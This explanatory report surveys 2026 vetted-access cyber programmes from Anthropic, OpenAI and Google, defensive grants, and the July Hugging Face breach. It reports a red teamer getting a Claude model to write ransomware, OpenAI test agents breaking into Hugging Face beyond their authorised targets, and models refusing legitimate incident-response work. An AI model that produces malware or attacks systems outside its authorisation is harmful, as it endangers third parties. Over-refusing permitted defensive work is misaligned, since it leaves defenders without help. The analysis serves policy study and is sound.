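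Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described joining the programme in April as a professional red teamer. Anthropic approved the application within days and warned that ransomware would remain off limits, but Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware on request. Helton concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". However, Helton was a security professional who belonged in the programme, so the episode is better evidence of a weakness in the filter that should have stopped an approved user from doing prohibited work. This is a single account of an older model under the old rules, and Helton did not report testing whether the ransomware worked.

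### The comparison with banks

Helton compares the programme with the "know your customer" duties of American banks, which must identify their customers to make it harder for criminals to move money through the banks.

1. **Identification.** A bank attaches a real identity to every account before opening it. Anthropic does this with the passport and selfie or the business registration.
2. **Due diligence.** A bank establishes what normal activity looks like for a customer so that unusual activity stands out. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their work, and its September approval email limited the looser filters to the uses that the applicant had described.
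3. **Enhanced due diligence.** A bank looks harder at riskier customers and keeps watching them. Anthropic's tiers do the same, with more evidence and tighter controls for more dangerous work.

The second part carries over least well. A bank knows what a customer earns and where the money goes, so a sudden transfer of a million dollars stands out. Writing an exploit doesn't stand out in the same way, because it is routine work for a penetration tester. Anthropic also can't see where an exploit goes once the user copies it, whereas a bank knows which account received a payment.

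Banks also vet customers because the law requires it. Helton points out that the Bank Secrecy Act and the PATRIOT Act made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money, and that "willful blindness" was no defence. Anthropic's checks come from its own programme terms, so it can change the evidence it demands from applicants whenever it likes. Its target for a decision went from two business days in July to seven in October, and now depends on the tier. Helton could not tell whether the company wanted legal protection or was worried about safety, and expected the first lawsuit over an AI-assisted attack to show whether such checks help a developer in court.

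### Monitoring as a condition of entry

Because the entry checks cannot establish intent, Anthropic relies on monitoring what users do after they are approved. With a few exceptions, users must let it retain their data. It keeps Mythos-class traffic for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests, which may each look harmless alone. It has promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee views it. The programme reduces filters but does not remove them, and Anthropic warns that approved users will still run into wrongful refusals. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, therefore overstates the benefit when it describes security specialists as accepting closer surveillance in return for models without filters.

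Anthropic has made two concessions to organisations that object to data retention. Some already have an exemption that lets them use Fable or Mythos with zero data retention, and they can use the programme for internal work on the same terms. Others will be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic is introducing in phases from autumn 2026, to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June retention rules still apply to non-enterprise subscribers. The volunteer maintainer's requests will therefore be stored on Anthropic's servers, while a large bank may be able to store its own.

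With customer-held monitoring, alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This could work well against a rogue employee or a stolen account, because the customer knows what its staff should be doing. It would be much weaker if the customer itself were misusing the model, because it would be reviewing alerts about its own conduct.

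Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not yet let people review the automatic safety flags. Its customers can therefore join the programme only if they already have a retention exemption, which shows how much Anthropic depends on human review.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. This power is hard to avoid because the company would have to cut off a stolen account within minutes, without waiting for a hearing. But it can harm honest users whose work looks suspicious, such as a red team that loses access in the middle of a test. In its earlier rules, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered a form for appeals. People whose accounts it bans can also appeal, but Anthropic's own Safeguards team handles the case.

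## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began vetting security workers through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to use its strongest model, whereas OpenAI set up identity checks that any security worker could try to pass. OpenAI has since reorganised the scheme several times. It is now part of a suite of security products called Daybreak and has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

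### From the pilot to thousands of users

The pilot opened on February 5 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that could work on its own for hours or days. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these measures might hinder legitimate security work while it was still adjusting them. Individuals could reduce these obstacles by passing an automated identity check. Researchers and teams needing a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Members still could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

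OpenAI wanted defenders to be using its models before other models with similar hacking skills appeared. It expected many such models soon, some with open weights.

On April 14, a week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, and planned to automate them over time. The post didn't mention Anthropic, but its timing made the comparison with Glasswing obvious.

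The contrast with Glasswing was smaller than it sounded, because most of those thousands would get OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer interruptions. The same post introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, which OpenAI limited to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, without saying how many. That group is the fairer comparison with Glasswing. Two days later, OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but that their access should grow with trust.

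In May, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils "Daybreak"* lists them as the default model, the same model with safeguards better suited to verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for red teaming and penetration testing. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, only about 30 partners could use the new version at first, according to CyberMaterial. For a while, OpenAI's most permissive model was therefore available to a smaller group than Glasswing, which was then growing to about 200 members.

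### Models trained to refuse less

OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red on August 10. Daybreak Blue loosens the classifiers, as Anthropic's programme does, but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI therefore also trains separate models for cybersecurity and offers them through Daybreak Red.

GPT-5.4-Cyber was the first of these. It could analyse compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software, without the source code. This helps defenders work out what a suspicious file does. GPT-5.5-Cyber came next, then GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber on November 5.

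OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for the effect of the extra training. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
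| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

One request was for a tool that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, the password store on Apple computers, and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while the other three setups refused. A penetration tester might need this tool to show a client what an intruder could take from a laptop, but a thief could use it to get into someone's accounts. OpenAI therefore relies much more heavily on vetting to control who can get such a tool from GPT-5.6-Cyber.

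OpenAI wrote this test itself and filled it with the kind of work that Red is meant to allow. The 2.0% therefore means that a Blue member who wants a full attack chain will almost never get one, but Blue may still be useful for analysing malware or checking patches. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI acknowledged persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had built for specialists.

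GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests, beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI said this was because its reports were shorter and less detailed.

In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while working on a task in a test environment. Vetting can't prevent this kind of accident, because an honest tester with every permission may still start an agent that attacks somebody else's machine. OpenAI therefore also trained GPT-6 Cyber to keep to the targets its user has authorised.

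*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the safety test that OpenAI built for the launch. The model gets a hard assignment and is surrounded by supporting services that are deliberately easy to hack, and attacking any of them counts as a violation. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations from the new model.

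That is a large improvement, but the test may overstate it. OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber's training had included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). A model trained on one version of a trap will probably do better on another version than on a new kind of trap.

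### What Blue and Red unlock

Individuals and governments apply to Daybreak through separate forms, and companies apply from inside OpenAI's products. Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security skills and the work it wants to do. A purchase or contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Since September 1 they have also needed hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in.

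Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Red is for authorised security assessments and vulnerability research. A member's access also depends on the model. The table shows the access available at the end of November, according to OpenAI's help page.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
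| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Only organisations that already had it |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Available |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with a separate approval |

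Blue alone doesn't change the safeguards on the newest models. Since individuals can normally get only Blue, a freelance researcher has to choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one with the standard safeguards. Riley reported on November 5 that OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. The help page's rules don't mention this access, so it may cover only a small group, or OpenAI may have changed its plans within the month.

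After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's Codex app it is off by default, so the user also has to turn it on. This limits accidents because an employee doing ordinary programming still has the ordinary safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere.

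Red keeps some safeguards. All members must accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids compromising a system with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. They may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. They may not resell their access, build it into a product or let a client use it, but companies that want to do so can apply to a separate partner programme.

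These rules depend on members' honesty as much as Anthropic's do. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI concedes that asking for identification and a professional reason will not prevent all misuse, and it relies on its other safeguards to catch some of what remains.

### Convergence with Anthropic

By autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI had tiered access, with a lower tier open to individuals and the more dangerous work reserved for organisations. Anthropic had moved from a small invited group to open applications, and OpenAI required a second approval for its strongest cyber model. Google also gave vetted defenders early access when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

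OpenAI tightened its scheme largely because its models had become more dangerous. In August it delayed Astra after tests showed that the model could have critical hacking abilities, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for grading dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it withheld some of the model's cyber capabilities from the general public, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical. The tighter restrictions were consistent with OpenAI's April announcement that models trained to be more permissive would need more restrictive deployment.

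Anthropic's Defense Access lets approved individuals use Mythos, its strongest model, with looser filters. OpenAI had promised wider access than Anthropic, but it doesn't loosen the filters on GPT-6.2 Astra for approved individuals. OpenAI may still be less restrictive in other ways. For instance, Anthropic requires a second application before a penetration-testing firm works on clients' systems, while OpenAI's general rules require only the client's explicit permission.

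### The dispute over Daybreak Blue data

On October 30, OpenAI emailed Daybreak Blue members to say that from November 29 it would use their sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse". Business and enterprise accounts were exempt.

Members had reason to think OpenAI would not train on their sessions. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, explains that Daybreak users had to turn on a feature called Advanced Account Security, which automatically switched off the use of their data for training. The email said that OpenAI would use Blue sessions even when training was switched off.

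Members objected partly because their sessions often contain details of unpublished, unpatched flaws, many of them in clients' systems, and a tester who has promised a client confidentiality cannot put those details into a training set. Johnson reported that some also feared OpenAI would use their work to train models that compete with their own businesses.

OpenAI backed down within hours. In a second email, it promised personal-account users a separate way to opt out, according to AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026), which drew on earlier press reports. The setting had not appeared by November 4, and OpenAI kept the right to use sessions for safety purposes if they were flagged in a safety review. AI Founders also reported that individuals would lose API access to Blue on November 20, leaving a business account as the only way to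 use it from their own software.

Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training. He described the email as an administrative step that would let OpenAI use data from high-risk activity to prevent abuse, and said the company did not intend to train on defenders' work. The email's wording doesn't fit this explanation well, because the word "including" makes better safeguards only one of the purposes. OpenAI may have worded a narrow policy badly, but the members who objected had read the email correctly.

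The episode showed that when people have no business contract, a developer can use an email to change the terms on which it holds their most sensitive work.

### Evidence of results

There is little independent evidence of what Trusted Access has achieved, and the best of it comes from companies that fixed flaws OpenAI's models had found. Google repaired a serious flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, after GPT-5.6-Cyber found that V8 was wrongly skipping a safety check on certain numbers. An attacker could have used this to read or overwrite memory. In early work on Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Riley wrote that Mozilla had shipped fixes for many of them, while Johnson reported that all had been patched.

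OpenAI reported these flaws itself, so they show what the models can do when its researchers use them, but very little about what vetted members do with them. The main evidence from a member in the August announcement is a testimonial from Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps. He said that in under a day GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work that earlier models had not managed in weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose the quotation, and Atkinson didn't say what the work was. Neither that announcement nor Johnson's and Riley's reports on GPT-6 Cyber included a count of the flaws members had found or fixed, so there is no figure to compare with Glasswing's 129,000.

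An outside test also casts some doubt on how much the separate models add. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Irregular, an AI security lab, found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's set of challenges. Red members can already use Astra with fewer refusals, so if Irregular is right, the main gains from the new model are better performance on long tasks and a better chance that it leaves other people's systems alone.

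## Defensive products and grants for organisations without model access

Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program suit organisations whose security staff can question a model and judge its answers. Many hospitals, town governments and small software companies have no such staff. AI developers offer them finished results, such as a list of flaws with suggested repairs, directly or through a security firm. During 2026 the developers also promised free scans and more than $1 billion in credits to defenders with little money, but they have published very little about who received the help or what it achieved.

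### A scan with Claude Security

Claude Security reads a customer's source code and reports the flaws it finds. Since August 21, Anthropic has let companies on its Enterprise plan run these scans on Mythos 5 and pay for the computing at their usual rates.

Suppose a company makes appointment-booking software for clinics. An administrator turns on Claude Security, and an engineer chooses which code to scan. Mythos then finds that patients can open anyone's booking by typing its number into the web address, because the software never checks whose booking it is. The engineer receives a description of the flaw, its category in a standard list of software weaknesses, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*, each finding also covers the likely impact and how to reproduce the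 problem.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the tool can put its fix on a branch, a separate copy of the code, but someone at the company must approve the change. Engineers cannot give Mythos instructions directly. To rework a fix, they use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with the models the company already has. A request for an exploit would go to those same models, whose filters block most work of that kind.

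Anthropic has fixed the request in advance, which lowers the risk of misuse because jailbreaking usually involves sending many requests and adjusting them. The customer still supplies the code, so an attacker could try hiding instructions to the model in a comment. Anthropic wrote that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its task, but did not describe them.

How much protection this gives depends on the flaw. For a memory error, the steps to reproduce it may only crash the program, and turning a crash into a break-in takes much more work. For the booking flaw, the steps to reproduce it are the attack itself, because changing the number lets the attacker read a stranger's appointment. Anthropic says Claude Security is for scanning code the customer owns, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. Anyone can copy an open-source project into their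 own account.

A scan also leaves out a lot of defensive work. It can't test whether an intruder could combine a flaw in the booking software with a badly configured server, or help an investigator who has found a strange file on a hospital computer and needs to ask questions about it. It is no use to an organisation that has no source code. The clinics in this example bought their software, so they benefit only if the company that wrote it runs the scan and sends out the fix.

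### Delivery through security firms

Clinics like these can still get help from a security supplier that has access to a strong model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announces an expansion of the company's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program and names 16 partners, among them the consultancies Accenture and PwC and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Partners use Daybreak Blue or Daybreak Red for their customers, who never get the model itself. They agree the limits of each job with the customer and review the findings before anyone acts on them. By September 3 the partners offered more than 35 products and services that use the Daybreak models.

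A partner's staff can question the model freely, so they can carry out penetration tests and investigate break-ins, which a fixed scan cannot do. But OpenAI then has to trust the staff of every partner. It lists safeguards including identity checks, logging and human oversight, which it says depend on the type of work.

Anthropic's version relies more on fixed-purpose products. Many security companies had already built tools on Claude Opus, and in August Anthropic was working with them to add Mythos 5. A firm that wants to build such a tool registers its interest with Anthropic. A firm that wants to use its own access on clients' systems needs approval beyond ordinary membership in the Cyber Verification Program.

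Google introduced the Fairwind Program for governments and trusted partners on September 2 (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The program favours defenders such as healthcare providers and telecommunications companies (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). Some members get Gemini for cyber, a specialised model, which they can also run inside CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes patches. Google checks each applicant's history, and members must track how their employees use the model.

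Fairwind members may give Gemini for cyber only to their own security teams and may not share or resell access. This keeps the number of users small but seems to prevent security firms from using the model for their clients. Applications go through a Google Cloud account team, so an organisation that uses another cloud provider must first become a Google customer. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google gave no prices or selection criteria when it announced an earlier version of the model in July. The Fairwind page now gives a fair idea of who qualifies but still lists no prices.

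### Credits, grants and free scans

Several programmes are for defenders who can't afford these products.

| Programme | Announced | What it offers | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programme for state and local governments | June 2026 | Up to $15 million in credits, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments |
| Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic) | August 21 | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help open-source maintainers with security |
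| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI) | September 3 | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | Utilities, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers |
| OSS Scanner (Anthropic) | October 8 | Free, repeated scans | Established open-source projects that many people depend on |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (Anthropic) | October 8 | Models, on-site engineers and threat research | Companies that protect power, water and transport systems |

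The announced amounts are mostly credits that defenders can spend only on the developer's own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* made this point about the largest pledge. Developers have offered much less in cash, including in Project Glasswing. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is 80 times the $12.5 million in grants for open-source security that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March from seven organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

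Through the Defender Advantage Fund, Anthropic plans to support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software to withstand whole classes of attack. It is starting with a few large pilot grants, so most of the credits will probably go to established organisations first. In August it promised to share details of the first recipients within weeks, but it appears not to have published a list yet.

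Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a service for projects that have many users or whose code handles files and messages from strangers. The service typically turns down new projects. A small file-compression library would have a mixed case, because it opens untrusted files but may have few users. Anthropic also says the service suits projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it gives the least help to the volunteers who are furthest behind.

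Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports early results in which penetration testers checked 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. This is much better than at curl, where most of the reports with a verdict described no vulnerability. Part of the gap may be due to who judged the reports, since curl's maintainers judged the ones they received, and Anthropic admits that its reports can be wrong about a project's security assumptions.

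Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on one of the internet's main encryption libraries. Arapov found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, and especially useful when they came with a working exploit. OSS Scanner's reports include working exploits, which Anthropic can provide because it sends the reports only to a project's core maintainers.

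Unchecked reports have no 90-day disclosure deadline, which takes some pressure off the maintainers but also removes a reason to hurry. The maintainers have little recourse if a report is wrong, because Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*.

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects by November 2. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. The dashboard covers all of Anthropic's reports, so it can't show whether projects that use OSS Scanner repair flaws faster.

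Anthropic's infrastructure programme gives this help to the companies that protect infrastructure operators. The 11 founding partners include the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation and the industrial security firms Dragos and Nozomi Networks. Anthropic plans to begin with "a small cohort of providers" to learn what works (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

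**OpenAI's billion.** OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets a target for defenders to use the full amount within six months, or by early March 2027. The company is starting in the United States. Applying is easy, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that filling in the form guarantees neither funding nor access to the models.

OpenAI's only published example of results comes from before the pledge. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. It says teams used this support to write patches and confirm they worked while water service continued. It did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

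### What reaches a small organisation

A hypothetical utility supplies water to a town of 5,000 people and has one employee who looks after its computers. It writes no software, so Claude Security and OSS Scanner can help it only indirectly, by improving products it buys. It could ask OpenAI for credits, since water systems are a priority. It might also get help through Anthropic's infrastructure programme if its supplier is a partner.

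Credits would solve only part of the utility's problem. Axios's *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that infrastructure organisations have long lacked staff and time as well as money. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak in September. If OpenAI divided its $1 billion evenly among that many, each would have $500,000 to spend over six months. One employee could not review all the findings that this much scanning might produce.

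Training may matter more than credits. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat warnings with thousands of American public bodies, including schools and utilities. The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, said the pilot would include organisations of different sizes and skill levels, and that it would publish guidance and lessons learned. Those lessons could be the first evidence about small defenders from an organisation other than a model developer, although OpenAI is a partner in the pilot.

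Anthropic's help for governments is smaller. Its $15 million would cover 150 local governments at $100,000 each. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reported that the program pays for publicly available models but not Mythos. Anthropic said that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 flaws within hours, but did not say how many the team had repaired. By October, according to Constantin, the company said it had given models and technical support to more than half of US states. States have far more staff than towns do, so this shows little about small governments.

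The customer usually pays the security firm, since partners sell their products and services as businesses. Anthropic has not said whether the partners in its infrastructure programme get the models free or who pays for the computing (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*). Even if Anthropic covers that cost, somebody still has to pay for the days a consultant spends at the utility. OpenAI's credits can go directly to the utility, but its form treats partner services as separate, and an applicant might not get them.

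The maker of a pump controller writes the patch, but the utility usually has to install it on equipment that may run for decades. Constantin writes that operators often can't shut these systems down, so known flaws can stay open for years. Sabin adds that it is unclear how Anthropic's partners will test and install fixes without interrupting service. OpenAI's water example suggests that utilities can sometimes do it, at least with a lot of outside help after an attack.

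The utility would also come to depend on companies it has little influence over. When OpenAI's credits run out, the utility will have to pay for the service or stop using it, and public money may not be available to replace the credits. StateScoop reported that state and local governments were already struggling with cuts to federal cybersecurity funding, including for MS-ISAC.

Security firms that serve many utilities will hold lists of those utilities' unrepaired flaws. Accenture, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and PwC are partners in both OpenAI's programme and Anthropic's infrastructure programme, so a break-in at one of them could expose customers of both programmes.

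Belonging to both protects these firms if one developer withdraws a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June. A firm with two suppliers can switch its product to the other's model, or fall back on a weaker model such as Opus. The utility can't do this, because it bought a finished product and the security firm chooses which model runs inside it.

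## The Hugging Face breach and the responders who were refused

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team asked leading American models to help work out what the intruder had done, but the models refused much of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Within days, opponents of restrictions on American models were citing the episode as proof that filters hurt defenders.

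### The refusals

Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, describes a monitoring system in which a language model sorts security alerts to separate real signals from daily noise. Several alerts, taken together, exposed the break-in. The company did not name the model.

The team then had to find out what the intruder had touched, using a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys. The company's later technical report, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, dates the recovered actions from early on July 9 to the afternoon of July 13 and sorts them into about 6,280 groups. Most of the actions failed, so anyone reading the log from start to finish would spend most of their time on actions that led nowhere. The responders needed to find the steps that had worked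 and list every password and key the intruder might have copied.

The responders first sent this work to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' filters blocked their requests, which had to include large amounts of the real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the models at first, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

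Switching between those two models would not have helped much. Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to an older Opus model, and Anthropic's filters on Opus blocked both exploit work and mass data theft by default. An intrusion log may well contain both. Hugging Face has not said which requests failed, but even partial refusals do a lot of harm in this kind of work, because a filter is most likely to block the passages that look most dangerous, leaving gaps in the timeline where responders most need detail.

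An attacker whose attack had mostly failed could submit the same log and ask which steps had come closest to working, so there was a reason to make the filters cautious.

### What GLM-5.2 contributed

The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and had AI agents go through the whole log. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. They also extracted indicators of compromise, traces that help a security team recognise the same intruder elsewhere. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days.

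That is the company's own estimate, and it is relative to a normal investigation, so it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would have compared with Opus without filters. Hugging Face did not say how many of the model's findings its analysts had to correct. Later work provided some independent check on the events themselves, since OpenAI (2026) contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem and worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its own understanding of what the models had done.

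Running the model locally also kept attacker data and credentials inside Hugging Face's environment. An intrusion log can contain passwords and keys that still work, and sending it to a hosted model puts a copy on another company's servers. Revoking a key makes the copy of it harmless, but the team may have to read the log to learn which keys to revoke.

Hugging Face's disclosure credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the log, not with removing the intruder, so some headlines, such as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), gave the model too much credit. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) is closer to the disclosure. It places the model's role in the forensic review, after the security team had contained the intrusion. The analysis probably helped the team decide what to clean up. The refusals therefore slowed the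 responders, but there is no evidence that they let the intruder do more damage.

The clean-up was also well ahead of OpenAI's investigation. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 to have some stolen credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

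### The argument over filters

Hugging Face called its experience "the asymmetry problem" because the filters delayed the people repairing the damage while no usage policy restrained the attacker. When it wrote the disclosure, it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one, but it thought the problem was the same in both cases.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in an interview for Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that a team in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. Open models, he said, let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". On X he wrote that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need more powerful models without restrictions. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London,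 told AsiaOne that the gap would widen as open-weight models became more powerful. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

Delangue runs a business that depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack. His company took a more moderate position in its disclosure, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

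OpenAI's admission on July 21 weakened part of the argument. The attacker was a combination of OpenAI's own models, which the company was testing with reduced refusals and without its usual filters. The attacker lacked restraints, as Hugging Face had said, but only because a closed developer had removed them. The incident therefore doesn't show that criminals could have done the same with a model anyone can download. Criminals may be close to that ability, however. Forlini noted that the security company Sysdig had reported a fully autonomous ransomware attack earlier that month.

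The complaint that models refuse defenders holds regardless of who the attacker was. SC Media quoted Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, who had "hit the same wall" and still used Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models blocked more legitimate analysis. Defenders who do this give up a better model to avoid its filters.

Relaxing the filters for anyone who reports an emergency would not work, because attackers could make false reports. AsiaOne reported that in recent breaches attackers had tricked models into treating their requests as legitimate defence work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told AsiaOne that developers should keep their safeguards but replace the single layer of refusals with "controlled capability allocation". Vetted access is a form of this.

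The responders do not appear to have had vetted access when the attack came. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme only afterwards, and Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no approval from Anthropic. The episode is therefore good evidence of how filters affect defenders who have not been vetted, but much weaker evidence of how vetted access performs in an emergency. It does show that even a company full of AI specialists had apparently not arranged such access in advance.

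### Whether approval would have come in time

In July, Anthropic's programme aimed to decide on applications within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday, July 13, the day of the last recovered action, the decision would have been due on Wednesday. The log analysis took only hours with GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face published its disclosure on Thursday. A decision on Wednesday would have come too late for the first day, when a team most needs to know which credentials to revoke and which machines to rebuild.

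The intruder spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and an application to the programme sent on a Saturday would not have been due for a decision until Tuesday. Approval would also have given the team less access than it wanted, because the programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable. Requests that the programme's filters classed as prohibited would still have been blocked, perhaps including requests about the parts of the log that dealt with data theft.

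A decision on Wednesday would still have had some value, because investigations go on long after the first day. On July 16 Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data, and it published its technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

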